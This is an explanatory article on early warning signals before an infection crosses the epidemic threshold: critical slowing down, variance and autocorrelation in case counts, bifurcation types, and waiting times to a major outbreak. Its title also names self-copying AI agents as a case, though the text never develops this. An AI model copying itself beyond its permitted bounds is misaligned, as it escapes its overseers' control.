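# Early warning signals before an epidemic threshold is crossed: critical slowing down, outbreak sizes and the case of self-copying AI agents

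## What is the epidemic threshold, and what would count as a warning of it?

In epidemiology, an early warning signal is a statistic of case counts whose trend changes before an infection can sustain itself in a population. The epidemic threshold is the point where the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that one case causes, equals 1. An infection with a lower R dies out unless new cases keep arriving from outside, but it can spread and persist without them once R exceeds 1. Measles in a well-vaccinated country is below the threshold, and a slow fall in vaccination can raise its R above 1. Researchers ask whether the small outbreaks that occur below the threshold change recognisably as R rises, so that a health agency could notice the rise before an epidemic made it obvious.

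### R and the threshold

Suppose that 100 travellers bring an infection home and that R is 0.5. They infect 50 people on average, those 50 infect 25, and each later generation of cases is again half the size of the last. The total is about 200 cases, including the travellers. At R = 0.9 the generations run 100, 90, 81, 73, and the total is about 1,000. At R = 1.1 they run 100, 110, 121, 133, and keep growing until too few people can still catch the infection. The tenth generation after the travellers has about 35 cases at R = 0.9 and about 260 at R = 1.1. The epidemic threshold is R = 1. *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* (O’Dea and Drake, 2018) describes it as the point beyond which a major outbreak becomes possible.

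With an average below 1, a particular case can still infect five or ten people, but no chain of infections can go on forever. At R = 0.5, the expected number of cases in the tenth generation after a single first case is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Because cases come in whole numbers, the chance that the chain lasts that long can't exceed the expected number of cases, so it is at most one in a thousand. At R = 0.9, chains still end, but some last a long time, and the same argument needs 66 generations to reach one in a thousand.

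R depends on the population as well as on the pathogen. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the value of R when everyone is susceptible. The effective reproduction number is its value under present conditions, with some people already immune. *The statistics of epidemic transitions* (Drake, Brett and colleagues, 2019) uses as its main example a vaccination model in which R0 is 17. The effective number in that model is 17 times the share of newborns who go unvaccinated, once that level of coverage has had its full effect on the population. Coverage of 95% gives 0.85 and coverage of 94% gives 1.02, so a single percentage point separates an infection that dies out from one that can persist. The effective number is the one that drifts, though many authors write R0 for both.

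### Introductions, and why the infection stays visible

A subcritical infection (one with R below 1) would die out and leave nothing to measure without introductions, which are cases that come from outside the monitored population. Examples are a hunter who catches a virus from an animal and a passenger who arrives with measles. An introduction and all the cases that descend from it form a transmission chain, and many chains consist of only the first case.

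Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, list infections that behave this way. Monkeypox and Nipah virus spill over from animals and spread weakly between people. Measles returns in short chains of transmission to regions that had eliminated it, and smallpox did much the same in the last years before its eradication. O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, model this behavior by adding a low rate of imported infection. Infection in their model would otherwise disappear once vaccination passes 90%, but imports keep it at a low level, and any warning has to come from fluctuations in that level.

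Case counts are also ambiguous because they rise with introductions as well as with R. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated R at 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42) from monkeypox surveillance in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1980–1984. Later reports put the incidence of human monkeypox about 20 times higher than in the years after smallpox eradication. If introductions had held steady, R would have had to rise to about 0.97, close to the threshold, to produce that increase. Twenty times as many infections from animals would also have produced it with R unchanged, leaving the virus no closer to sustained spread. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith point out that total incidence cannot distinguish between these explanations, although the sizes of individual transmission chains can help.

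A growing case count does not by itself show that R is approaching 1. In an extreme case simulated in *Modeling spillover dynamics*, transmission between people was set to zero and only the rate of spillover from animals rose, yet human infections increased.

### What the counts measure

Two counts appear in this literature. Prevalence is the number of people infected at a given moment, and incidence is the number of new cases in a period, such as a week. If five people fall ill every week and each stays infected for two weeks, incidence is five per week and prevalence is about ten.

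Much of the theory describes prevalence, but Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, note that health services seldom collect it except in special surveys or closed settings such as hospitals. They usually have incidence data instead, and these often arrive late, because a case is recorded when the patient reaches a clinic, not on the day of infection. Successive weeks also resemble each other more in prevalence than in incidence. A person who is ill for three weeks adds to prevalence in all three but to incidence only once, so prevalence carries over from week to week even without new infections.

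The statistics themselves are simple. Take ten weeks of new cases in an imaginary town:

0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 5, 4, 2, 0, 0

There were 20 cases over ten weeks, so the mean is 2 per week. The variance measures how widely the weekly counts spread around that mean. It is the average of the squared differences between each count and the mean, which here is 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 2.

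Two ratios compare the spread of the weekly counts with their mean. The index of dispersion is the variance divided by the mean, which in this town is 4/2 = 2. If cases occurred independently of one another at a steady rate, the index would be close to 1. A higher value suggests that cases come in clusters or that the rate is changing. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which here is 2/2 = 1. Doubling every weekly count would raise the index of dispersion to 4 but leave the coefficient of variation at 1.

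Autocorrelation measures how much the series resembles itself one step earlier. A week above the mean tends to follow another week above the mean in this series, and quiet weeks also sit together. To put a number on it, multiply each week's deviation from the mean by the next week's, add up the nine products (27) and divide by the sum of the squared deviations (40). The result is 0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that each week's deviation carries over almost whole to the next. Now shuffle the same ten counts:

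4, 5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 5, 3, 0, 1

Only the order of the values has changed, so the mean, the variance and both ratios are the same as before. The autocorrelation, which depends on order, has dropped to almost zero.

Ten weeks are far too few for real use. Analysts usually compute each statistic over a moving window of recent data, slide the window forward and look for a trend. In *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017) tried windows of 100, 200 and 300 weeks on simulated infections. For an infection whose R rises slowly towards 1, their theory predicts that the mean, variance, index of dispersion and autocorrelation all rise, while the coefficient of variation stays flat. This is because an introduction is more likely to set off a long chain of infections when R is nearer to 1, and a long chain adds many cases and spreads them over many weeks.

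### Three tasks that share the word "warning"

Southall and colleagues observe that nearly all traditional work in statistical surveillance has aimed to detect outbreaks that have already begun. A surveillance program compares this week's count with what is usual for the season and raises an alarm if the excess is too large. Forecasting estimates how many people an outbreak already under way will infect and when it will peak. An early warning signal should instead show that R is drifting towards 1 while every outbreak is still small. Drake and colleagues remark that the many tools for following an epidemic are of little use before sustained transmission starts, and they want to fill that gap.

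Detecting an outbreak, forecasting its course and warning that R is nearing 1 are different tasks, as two hypothetical regions show. In the first, R is 0.4 and one traveller infects a dozen guests at a wedding. A detection system should catch the cluster, and a good forecast would show it dying out within a few generations, but the cluster is not evidence that R has risen. In the second region, R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten years, so the average introduction leads to 10 cases instead of 2, counting the introduced case. The danger has grown greatly, but the extra cases may be spread so thinly over the decade that no single week triggers an outbreak alarm.

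Crossing the threshold is also distinct from the start of the epidemic that may follow. Just above R = 1, a chain of transmission can still die out by chance, as Drake and colleagues stress. In the simplest random models of transmission, the probability of this is 1/R, so at R = 1.1 about nine introductions in ten still die out. Southall and colleagues call the interval between the crossing and the start of an epidemic the bifurcation delay, and they note that a series of minor outbreaks often occurs during it. They measure lead time, the amount of notice a signal gives, from detection to the crossing. Measuring to the first large epidemic instead would give a longer lead time for the same signal. A signal that appears only after the crossing has no lead time by their definition, but it could still reach a health department before the epidemic starts.

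A useful warning signal must also be absent when no threshold is approaching. Southall and colleagues divide performance into sensitivity, the share of series nearing a threshold in which the signal appears, and specificity, the share of other series in which it does not. Variance that rises before every epidemic is a poor warning if it rises just as often when R is constant.

### What pushes R upwards

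All of this assumes that R changes slowly. In Brett and colleagues' theory, transmission changes over a much longer time than a single infection lasts, so the fluctuations have time to adjust to the current R.

Falling vaccination is the driver researchers model most often. In a typical example, *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* simulates a measles-like infection with a threshold near 90% coverage, as vaccine uptake falls in a straight line from 92% to 70% over 15 years. Even if uptake holds steady, the susceptible group can grow as protection from vaccination or past infection wanes. It can also grow after a vaccination programme ends. Smallpox vaccine also protects against monkeypox, and each new generation since routine smallpox vaccination stopped has grown up without that protection.

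The pathogen can also change. Brett and colleagues list adaptation to a new host, which matters most for animal viruses that already infect people occasionally, and the evolution of variants that escape existing immunity. They add the "honeymoon effect", a driver that requires no change in policy or pathogen. After mass vaccination begins, an infection may become rare for years while there is a slow buildup of people who were missed by vaccination and no longer catch the disease in childhood.

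### Where the idea came from

Southall and colleagues trace the idea back to ecology and to Wissel, who proposed in 1984 to watch a system's return time (the time it takes to settle after a disturbance) for signs of a nearby threshold. A system recovers more and more slowly as it approaches a point where its stability changes, which physicists already knew as critical slowing down.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) brought together evidence from ecology, climate science, medicine and finance, and made critical slowing down a practical warning sign for systems that nobody can disturb on purpose. Natural shocks disturb almost every real system all the time. When recovery is slow, the effects of successive shocks accumulate, which raises the variance. Each state also resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the autocorrelation.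 In the paper's example of a harvested population, as heavier harvesting brought the population closer to collapse, the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

O'Regan and Drake developed the first such theory for infectious disease in 2013. Their signals predicted elimination well, with R falling towards 1 from above, but they found the approach from below much harder to detect, partly because their mathematics suited large numbers of infected people and a subcritical infection has few. Brett and colleagues rebuilt the theory in 2017 from a model of introductions and short chains. They acknowledged a 2003 forerunner, in which Jansen and collaborators looked for the threshold in the sizes of measles outbreaks as vaccine uptake declined. By 2020 Brett and Rohani, in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease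 emergence*, were testing the signals on records of mumps in England and pertussis in the United States.

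## Why do case counts fluctuate more, and for longer, as R approaches one?

Near the threshold, chains of transmission last longer and more of them are under way at once. The simplest model that shows this is the birth-death-immigration process, which statisticians first studied as a model of growing populations. Kobayashi (2020), in *Stochastic Modeling of an Infectious Disease Part I*, tentatively credits the first analysis to David Kendall in the late 1940s. In the epidemic version, an immigrant is a case introduced from outside, a birth is a new infection and a death is a recovery.

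### The model

The model follows a single number, n, the count of people infected at this moment. Three kinds of event change it:

- Introductions arrive at an average rate ζ, regardless of how many people are already infected.
- Each infected person infects others at rate β, so new infections occur at rate βn.
- Each infected person recovers at rate γ, so recoveries occur at rate γn.

An infection lasts 1/γ on average, and the infected person causes new cases at rate β throughout, so R0 = β/γ. If γ is 1 per week and β is 0.9 per week, infections last a week on average and R0 is 0.9. The model assumes that all infected people are equally infectious and that susceptible people never run short, so R0 equals the effective reproduction number. O'Dea and Drake describe the model as a common choice for infections that arrive from time to time but never spread widely enough to change the population's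 immunity.

Let μ be the average number infected. It gains βμ + ζ per week and loses γμ, which gives

dμ/dt = βμ + ζ − γμ = (R0 − 1)γμ + ζ.

If R0 is below 1, μ settles at the level where gains equal losses:

μ = (ζ/γ)/(1 − R0).

Counting cases gives the same answer. There are ζ introductions a week. When R0 is below 1, each leads on average to 1/(1 − R0) cases, including itself, and each case stays infected for an average of 1/γ weeks. The average number infected at any time is the product of the three, ζ/(γ(1 − R0)). At R0 = 1 the average never settles and rises by ζ every week. Above 1 it grows exponentially.

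### Disturbances that fade slowly

If a plane lands with ten infected passengers after the average has settled, the mean equation implies that the excess shrinks at rate (1 − R0)γ, so a fraction exp(−(1 − R0)γt) is left after time t. With γ = 1 per week and R0 = 0.5, about 1.4 extra infections are left on average after four weeks, including people infected directly or indirectly by the passengers. With R0 = 0.9, 6.7 are left. The excess takes 1.4 weeks to halve at R0 = 0.5 and almost seven weeks at R0 = 0.9.

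As R0 approaches 1, disturbances fade more slowly, which is the epidemic form of critical slowing down. At R0 = 1 the decay rate reaches zero, and a disturbance on average never fades. *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold* (O'Dea, Park and Drake, 2018) uses the decay rate to define how far a population is from the threshold.

The same rate appears in more detailed models. Drake and colleagues derive it for their vaccination model, in which R0 is 17 and infection lasts 22 days. The effective reproduction number replaces R0 in the formula. At 97% coverage the effective number is 0.51, and a disturbance takes about 45 days to shrink to 37% (1/e) of its size. At 95% coverage the effective number is 0.85 and the time is about 147 days. Lowering coverage by two percentage points more than triples the recovery time, although the infection could not sustain itself at either level.

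### From slow decay to larger fluctuations

The disturbances need not come from outside, because every infection and every recovery is a chance event that moves the count by one.

The variance follows from a balance between new disturbances and the decay of old ones. In the steady state, γμ people recover per week on average and the same number become infected or arrive infected, so there are 2γμ random steps a week. Each step adds 1 to the variance on average, because the count moves by one and the variance is an average of squares. Meanwhile deviations shrink at rate (1 − R0)γ, and their squares shrink twice as fast. Gains equal losses when 2γμ = 2(1 − R0)γ × variance, so

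variance = μ/(1 − R0) = (ζ/γ)/(1 − R0)².

The factor 1/(1 − R0) appears twice because a higher R0 means more infected people, and so more random steps, and also makes the effect of each step last longer.

*Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, 2018) lists the remaining formulas, which come from the same quantities. The table gives their values for one introduction a week and infections that last a week on average (ζ = γ = 1 per week).

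| Statistic of the number infected | Formula | R0 = 0.5 | R0 = 0.8 | R0 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (ζ/γ)/(1 − R0) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Variance | (ζ/γ)/(1 − R0)² | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Index of dispersion | 1/(1 − R0) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Coefficient of variation | (ζ/γ)^(−1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Autocorrelation at lag δ = 1 week | exp(−(1 − R0)γδ) | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Correlation time (weeks) | 1/((1 − R0)γ) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
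| Share of time with nobody infected | (1 − R0)^(ζ/β) | 25% | 13% | 8% |

The correlation time is the lag at which the autocorrelation has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%. It equals the mean and the index of dispersion in this table only because ζ and γ are both 1. With two introductions a week, the means would double to 4, 10 and 20, and the other two rows would not change.

The mean and variance grow mostly when R0 is already close to the threshold. Raising R0 from 0 to 0.5 doubles the mean from 1 to 2, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 is also enough to double the mean. The variance quadruples in each case.

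In this model, the weekly autocorrelation is the average share of currently infected people who were already infected a week ago or whose infection traces back to someone who was. At R0 = 0.9, ten people are infected on average, and about nine of them fit this description, while the tenth results from a new introduction. At R0 = 0.5, two people are infected on average, and only 1.2 of them fit it.

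### Longer chains that overlap

Kobayashi treats the number infected as a sum over "clans", each made up of one introduced case and its descendants. Because the clans don't affect one another, the model's total splits into the number of clans that still have someone infected and the number of people infected in each. With the table's rates, R0 = 0.5 gives an average of 1.4 such clans with 1.4 people infected in each. At R0 = 0.9, the averages are 2.6 clans and 3.9 people.

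As R0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average duration of a chain increases from 1.4 weeks to 2.6, while the correlation time increases from two weeks to ten. The average stays low because more than half of all introductions infect nobody, even at R0 = 0.9. The autocorrelation depends much more on the rare long chains, because they contain so many of the infected people. The chance that an introduction starts a chain lasting more than ten weeks is about 1 in 300 at R0 = 0.5 and 1 in 18 at R0 = 0.9. In a town with one introduction a week, such a chain would begin about once every six years at R0 = 0.5 and about three times a year at R0 = 0.9.

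The count stays high for weeks while one of these chains is running, and new introductions add further cases. Between chains, it can stay at zero or one for a while. This alternation makes the counts vary more and makes neighbouring weeks more alike.

### Telling a rise in R0 from a rise in introductions

In the first case in the table, R0 is 0.5 and there is one introduction a week. The mean can rise from 2 to 10 if either R0 rises to 0.9 or introductions rise to five a week.

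| Statistic | At the start | R0 rises to 0.9 | Introductions rise to 5 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| Index of dispersion | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Weekly autocorrelation | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Correlation time (weeks) | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The mean is ambiguous here, as total incidence was for monkeypox. The variance rises in both histories, though much further when R0 is the cause, so an upward trend alone does not identify the cause either. The index of dispersion, the autocorrelation and the correlation time respond to R0 but not to ζ, which cancels out of their formulas.

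The coefficient of variation does not change when R0 rises, but it falls when introductions become more frequent. It is therefore useless as a warning on its own. It could still help explain a rising mean, since a fall would suggest that introductions are the cause.

The mean also rises towards the threshold and is simpler to estimate than variance or autocorrelation, so O'Dea and Drake ask why anyone should bother with the other two. The mean is enough if ζ and γ are known and constant. Its formula then gives R0 = 1 − ζ/(γμ), and a mean of 10 in the worked example implies an R0 of 0.9. But if the true rate of introductions were five a week, the same mean would imply 0.5. For an infection that spills over from animals, ζ is usually unknown. O'Dea and Drake's own answer concerns changes in how many cases are reported, which also move the mean.

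This separation depends on everything else staying constant. Suppose that infections start to last twice as long and people infect others at half the previous rate. R0 is unchanged, but the mean and the correlation time both double, and the autocorrelation rises. The index of dispersion does not change, because it depends only on R0. However, the model assumes that introductions arrive singly and at a steady average rate. If they arrive in groups, or mostly in one season, the index rises with no change in transmission. A rise in both the index and the autocorrelation is therefore better evidence that R0 is rising than a rise in only one of them, though seasonal introductions could still raise both.

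### Why the usual theory fits badly when few people are infected

The standard mathematics of critical slowing down treats a system as a steady level plus small fluctuations that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Epidemic modellers usually derive this description with the linear noise approximation, which O'Regan and Drake used in 2013 and *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals* later applied to the waves of the pandemic. Southall and colleagues restrict the approximation to large numbers of infected people. Variance was the best predictor in O'Regan and Drake's models, according to *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing*.

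Below the threshold the number infected looks nothing like a bell curve. Its exact distribution follows from another balance. In the steady state, the count moves up from n to n + 1 as often as it moves down from n + 1 to n. If P(n) is the share of time with n people infected, then

P(n + 1)/P(n) = (βn + ζ)/(γ(n + 1)).

Repeating this step from n = 0 upwards gives a negative binomial distribution. At R0 = 0.9 with the table's rates, zero and one are the most likely counts, at 8% each, and the probabilities then decline slowly. Half the time seven or fewer people are infected, although the mean and standard deviation are both 10. A Gaussian distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 16% of its probability on negative counts.

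The approximation doesn't improve as R0 rises, even though more people are infected, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. The distribution also becomes more lopsided. Its skewness, which is zero for a bell curve, rises from 1.5 at R0 = 0.5 to 1.9 at R0 = 0.9. More introductions would improve the approximation. With a hundred a week instead of one, the standard deviation would be a tenth of the mean and the skewness at R0 = 0.9 would be 0.19.

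Brett and colleagues, in their 2017 paper, call the conventional theory invalid for emerging diseases. That is a little too strong for the variance and autocorrelation, because infections and recoveries in this model occur at rates proportional to the number infected, and in that special case a Gaussian approximation produces the same formulas for both. The approximation does not reproduce the shape of the distribution, including the long quiet spells and the occasional large outbreak. The distribution's tail affects how accurately the variance can be estimated. At R0 = 0.9, an estimate from a given number of independent observations would typically miss by almost twice as much as Gaussian theory predicts. Weekly counts with a correlation time of ten weeks are also far from independent, so a year of them carries much less information than 52 independent readings would.

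Brett and colleagues started from the birth-death-immigration process because it keeps counts as whole numbers that never fall below zero and has an exact solution. That solution let them calculate the probability of a given series of counts, which they needed for a formal test of whether R0 is rising.

### What happens when susceptible people run short

The exact solution assumes an endless supply of susceptible people. Brett and colleagues checked how much this assumption matters by simulating two models in which the supply is limited. In the SIS model, people become susceptible again as soon as they recover. In the SIRS model, recovery brings temporary immunity, which they set to last 5 or 25 years on average. They kept γ and ζ at 1 per week, varied the population from 100 people upwards, and held R0 constant in each run. They calculated every statistic from 4,000 weeks (about 77 years)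 of simulated data, far more than a health agency would have.

In the SIS model, the mean and variance always rose before the threshold, but less so in small populations. The index of dispersion, autocorrelation and correlation time peaked around R0 = 1 in large populations, but above the threshold in a population of only 100. The formulas for the simple process gave an upper bound for every signal except the coefficient of variation.

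Long immunity weakened the signals more. In the SIRS model with 100 people, they hardly responded to R0, because fewer than one person is infected on average whatever the value of R0. Someone who catches the infection leaves the susceptible group for about 261 weeks on average, with a week of illness followed by five years of immunity. A hundred people can therefore have at most 0.38 infections a week over the long run, and each infection lasts a week.

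Larger populations also run short of susceptible people, but less severely. In a population of 10,000 with an R0 of 0.9 and five years of immunity, a rough balance of infections against waning immunity puts about 11% of people in the immune group at any time. The effective reproduction number is then close to 0.8, and the mean number infected is about 4.4 instead of 10. In a population of a million, even 25 years of immunity lowers the mean only to about 9. The shortage affects the longest chains of infection most, because they use up the most susceptible people, and the warning signals depend on those chains. Part of the weakening in the signals is therefore accurate, since immunity is holding the effective reproduction number below R0.

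Brett and colleagues found that the index of dispersion behaved much the same in a population of a million with temporary immunity as in one of 10,000 without it. They judged the signals still informative in a population of a million for every setting they tried. Large populations behaved alike in all the models below the threshold, but differently above it. There, the coefficient of variation always fell in the SIS model, while in the SIRS model it could fall, rise or stay roughly flat, depending on the settings.

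## How does epidemic emergence differ from other tipping points?

Critical slowing down first drew attention as a warning of sudden collapse, such as a clear lake turning green. Most of the theory concerns the kind of threshold behind such collapses, called a fold bifurcation. A bifurcation is a point where a small change in conditions alters the number or stability of a system's steady states. The epidemic threshold is a different kind, called a transcritical bifurcation. Recovery from small disturbances slows before both. But a system that crosses a fold jumps to a distant state, whereas an infection normally settles at a level close to zero when R has just risen above 1.

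### Folds and sudden collapse

Near a fold, a system behaves like the equation

dx/dt = r − x².

Here x is the state of the system, such as the amount of vegetation, measured from its value at the threshold, and r is how far outside conditions are from the threshold. Mathematicians call the simplest equation for a type of bifurcation its normal form.

While r is positive, the system has two steady states, √r and −√r. The upper one is stable, so x returns to it after a small disturbance. The lower one is unstable, so if a shock pushes x below it, x keeps falling. The two states get closer as r falls, from 1 and −1 when r = 1 to 0.2 and −0.2 when r = 0.04, and they meet at r = 0. Once r drops below 0, neither exists, and the system has to move to some other state, which may be far away.

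*Illusions of Criticality* (2024) gives the example of Lake Erie, where too many nutrients cause a sudden shift from clear water to algae. *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) uses a classic model of grazing. With the paper's settings, vegetation shrinks gradually from 8.9 to 4.8 units as the grazing rate rises from 1 to 2.6, and then collapses to 0.4. It recovers only when the grazing rate falls to about 1.8, where it jumps to 7.7. Between 1.8 and 2.6, vegetation can be high or low at the same grazing rate, depending on what happened before. This is called hysteresis.

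Experiments have found warning signals before such collapses. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes laboratory studies of yeast and cyanobacteria, and an experiment in which researchers added a predator to a lake and used a neighbouring lake for comparison.

### A gradual change at R = 1

The normal form of the transcritical bifurcation is

dx/dt = rx − x².

Southall and colleagues derive it from the SIS model, in which infection gives no lasting immunity. In this model, x is the share of the population infected, r is 1 − 1/R0, and time is measured in units of 1/β, where β is the transmission rate.

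The steady states are 0 and r. Below the threshold r is negative, so zero is the only possible level of infection, and it is stable. At r = 0 the two states meet and exchange stability. Above the threshold, zero is unstable and the infection settles at r, which is 1% of the population at R0 = 1.01, 9% at 1.1 and 50% at 2. If R0 falls again, the infection level falls through the same values and reaches zero at the same threshold.

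Large shocks also have different effects before a fold than before an epidemic threshold. In *Resilience indicators*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2015) interpret slow recovery as a sign that a disturbance could easily tip an ecosystem into a contrasting state. This is right before a fold, because the distance from the stable state to the divide is only 2√r. The SIS model has no contrasting state below R0 = 1, so a planeload of infected passengers can cause a large outbreak, but it will still die out.

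Kuehn (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, nevertheless classes both bifurcations as critical. Under his definition, a bifurcation is critical if a system that has slowly followed a stable state can leave it quickly at the bifurcation point. At r = 0 the transcritical equation becomes dx/dt = −x², and any negative x moves away from zero ever faster. But the number of infected people cannot be negative, and positive values of x return to zero, so an infection cannot make the fast departure on which Kuehn's classification depends.

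### How fast the warning grows

The recovery rate follows from the normal form. Before a fold, suppose that a disturbance moves x from √r to √r + u. Then

dx/dt = r − (√r + u)² = −2√r·u − u².

When u is small, u² is negligible and the disturbance shrinks at rate 2√r. For the transcritical bifurcation, the same calculation gives a rate of |r| on both sides of the threshold. In ordinary time, the rate below the threshold is (1 − R0)γ, the decay rate of the birth-death-immigration process.

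Now add random noise of constant strength, which raises the variance by σ² per unit of time. Squared deviations shrink at twice the recovery rate, so in the steady state

variance = σ²/(2 × recovery rate).

The variance is σ²/(4√r) before a fold and σ²/(2|r|) before a transcritical bifurcation. Kuehn proves that these scaling laws, r^(−1/2) and 1/|r|, hold as long as conditions change slowly and the system is not too close to the threshold. When |r| shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the variance grows tenfold before a fold and a hundredfold before a transcritical bifurcation.

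In the birth-death-immigration process, the variance of prevalence grows as 1/(1 − R0)², faster than it would under constant noise, because the noise strengthens as the number infected rises. Between R0 = 0.5 and R0 = 0.9, the variance rises 25-fold, compared with fivefold under constant noise.

In Kuehn's general formula, the variance depends on the strength of the noise divided by the recovery rate, and both can vary with the parameter r. If the noise faded in proportion to |r| before a transcritical bifurcation, it would cancel the effect of slower recovery and the variance would stay flat. Kuehn simulates noise that fades this way in a model of a person squeezing a spring until it nearly buckles.

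The exponent affects estimates of when the threshold will arrive. Suppose the variance doubles over ten years while conditions move towards a threshold at a constant rate. If the system is approaching a fold, the distance to the threshold, r, has fallen to a quarter of its starting value and just over three years remain. If it is approaching a transcritical bifurcation with constant noise, r has halved and ten years remain. In the birth-death-immigration process, 1 − R0 has fallen to 71% of its starting value and about 24 years remain. These figures assume an exact measurement of the variance, which no surveillance record provides.

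### When the infection does jump

Some epidemic models have a backward bifurcation, which combines the threshold at R0 = 1 with a fold. A minimal equation is

dx/dt = rx + x² − x³.

The term x² makes the infection spread more easily once it is common, and x³ eventually limits it. Zero is still stable below r = 0 and unstable above. Just above the threshold, however, the infection climbs to about x = 1 instead of settling near zero. If r then falls, the infection persists until r = −0.25, where the endemic state disappears in a fold.

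Between those two values of r, the disease-free and endemic states are both stable. *The Failure of R0* notes that pushing R0 just below 1 therefore does not eradicate an established infection, which persists until R0 falls below a second, lower threshold. A large enough introduction can also grow while R0 is below 1. At r = −0.1, this happens when x exceeds 0.11.

The causes of backward bifurcation vary from model to model. In *A Carriage-Structured Model of Meningococcal Meningitis*, it is impossible without vaccination. *Backward bifurcation and hysteresis in models of recurrent tuberculosis* finds a related effect when people can be reinfected. The bifurcation at R0 = 1 can then be an ordinary forward one, but several endemic states coexist above R0 = 1, and for some parameter values one of them persists below it.

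Kuehn simulates a network of 100,000 people with 20 contacts each on average, where susceptible people drop infected contacts and replace them with susceptible ones. The chance of infection per contact rises slowly and crosses the epidemic threshold at 0.0201 per time step. The endemic state that branches off there goes through a fold. In the simulations, the full outbreak came only when the chance of infection was between about 0.05 and 0.07. The number of infected people showed no recognisable warning, but the variance in the number of links between susceptible people grew roughly as the theory predicts. The simulation held the infected share at zero whenever noise would have made it negative, so the lack of warning in the number infected is only weak evidence against signals in case counts.

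Case counts from before the crossing are unlikely to show whether the bifurcation ahead is forward or backward. While x is small, x² and x³ are negligible compared with rx, so disturbances shrink at rate |r| in both.

### A warning without a measure of harm

Kéfi and colleagues tested this limitation more widely by simulating ecological models approaching a fold, a transcritical bifurcation and a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady population starts to oscillate. They also simulated a sharp but continuous decline, and a smooth one with no bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation rose in every case, though less steeply in the smooth one. They conclude that the signals indicate growing sensitivity to disturbance, but not what kind of change is coming.

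The state of the system may offer further clues. For instance, a population heading for extinction through a transcritical bifurcation visibly declines towards zero. That clue is of little help with an emerging infection, which crosses the threshold in the other direction and starts from almost no cases.

In this work, "catastrophic" refers to the abruptness of a change, not to the damage it causes. Losing a species gradually is non-catastrophic, and so is the ordinary emergence of a deadly infection. Boettiger and colleagues say that warnings before gradual, reversible changes may be effectively "false positives" for someone managing an ecosystem, but a health agency would count a warning before R reaches 1 as correct, however gradual the change.

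Early warning signals don't measure how severe a disease is. Two infections with the same R0, recovery rate and rate of introductions produce the same fluctuations, even if one causes a runny nose and the other kills a tenth of its patients. The signals also can't be used to predict the eventual number of cases, because that depends on how far R rises after it crosses the threshold.

### The wait for a large outbreak

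Even after R passes 1, an epidemic starts only when an introduction does not die out by chance. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, calculate how long this takes. They find that the wait depends mainly on the number of introductions per year, a, and the yearly increase in R0, b.

If R0 is 1 at time zero, it is 1 + bt after t years. In the simplest case an introduction at that moment starts a major outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R0. Major outbreaks therefore begin at the rate

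a(1 − 1/R0) = abt/(1 + bt).

This rate is zero at the threshold itself and approaches a as R0 grows. Adding it up over time gives the probability that no major outbreak has begun by time t:

S(t) = e^(−at)(1 + bt)^(a/b).

The median wait is the time at which S(t) = 0.5. The table shows it for an R0 that rises by 0.1 a year. The last column shows the share of a fully susceptible population that would be infected, according to the standard epidemic formula, if R0 stayed at the value it had reached at the median wait.

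| Introductions | Median wait after R0 = 1 | R0 at that time | Share infected in the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 a year | 1.1 years | 1.11 | 19% |
| 1 a year | 4.2 years | 1.42 | 53% |
| 1 every 10 years | 16.8 years | 2.68 | 91% |

Rare introductions delay the epidemic but make it larger, because R0 keeps rising in the meantime. Dibble and colleagues found in simulations that longer delays led to larger outbreaks for a given disease and population. This pattern may not hold across different diseases. For example, a longer infectious period makes R0 rise faster for the same change in transmission, which can make the epidemic both earlier and larger.

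When introductions are frequent, the rate of introductions and the speed at which R0 rises matter about equally. With 12 introductions a year, doubling either one cuts the median wait from 1.1 years to 0.8. With one introduction every ten years, doubling the rate of introductions cuts the median wait from 16.8 years to 10.8, but doubling the speed at which R0 rises cuts it only to 13.5. By the time a rare introduction arrives, R0 is often so high that an epidemic is likely anyway. Dibble and colleagues call a system with rare introductions spark-limited and one with frequent introductions driver-limited. The wait is also longer if a few cases cause most of the transmission, because more introductions then die out.

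The formula was tested against 1,000 simulations of each of 7,200 combinations of settings, in populations of 100 to 10,000. It was broadly accurate but tended to give waits that were too short. This is partly because the simulations counted an outbreak as major only if it met strict criteria, including that at least 2.5% of the population be infected at once. The fit was worst in small populations where R0 rose slowly and introductions were frequent.

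During the wait, small clusters that die out are not evidence that R is below 1. Dibble and colleagues expect a driver-limited infection to cause a series of minor outbreaks before the major one, and those might still trigger an alarm. A spark-limited infection may cause hardly any cases before the epidemic itself.

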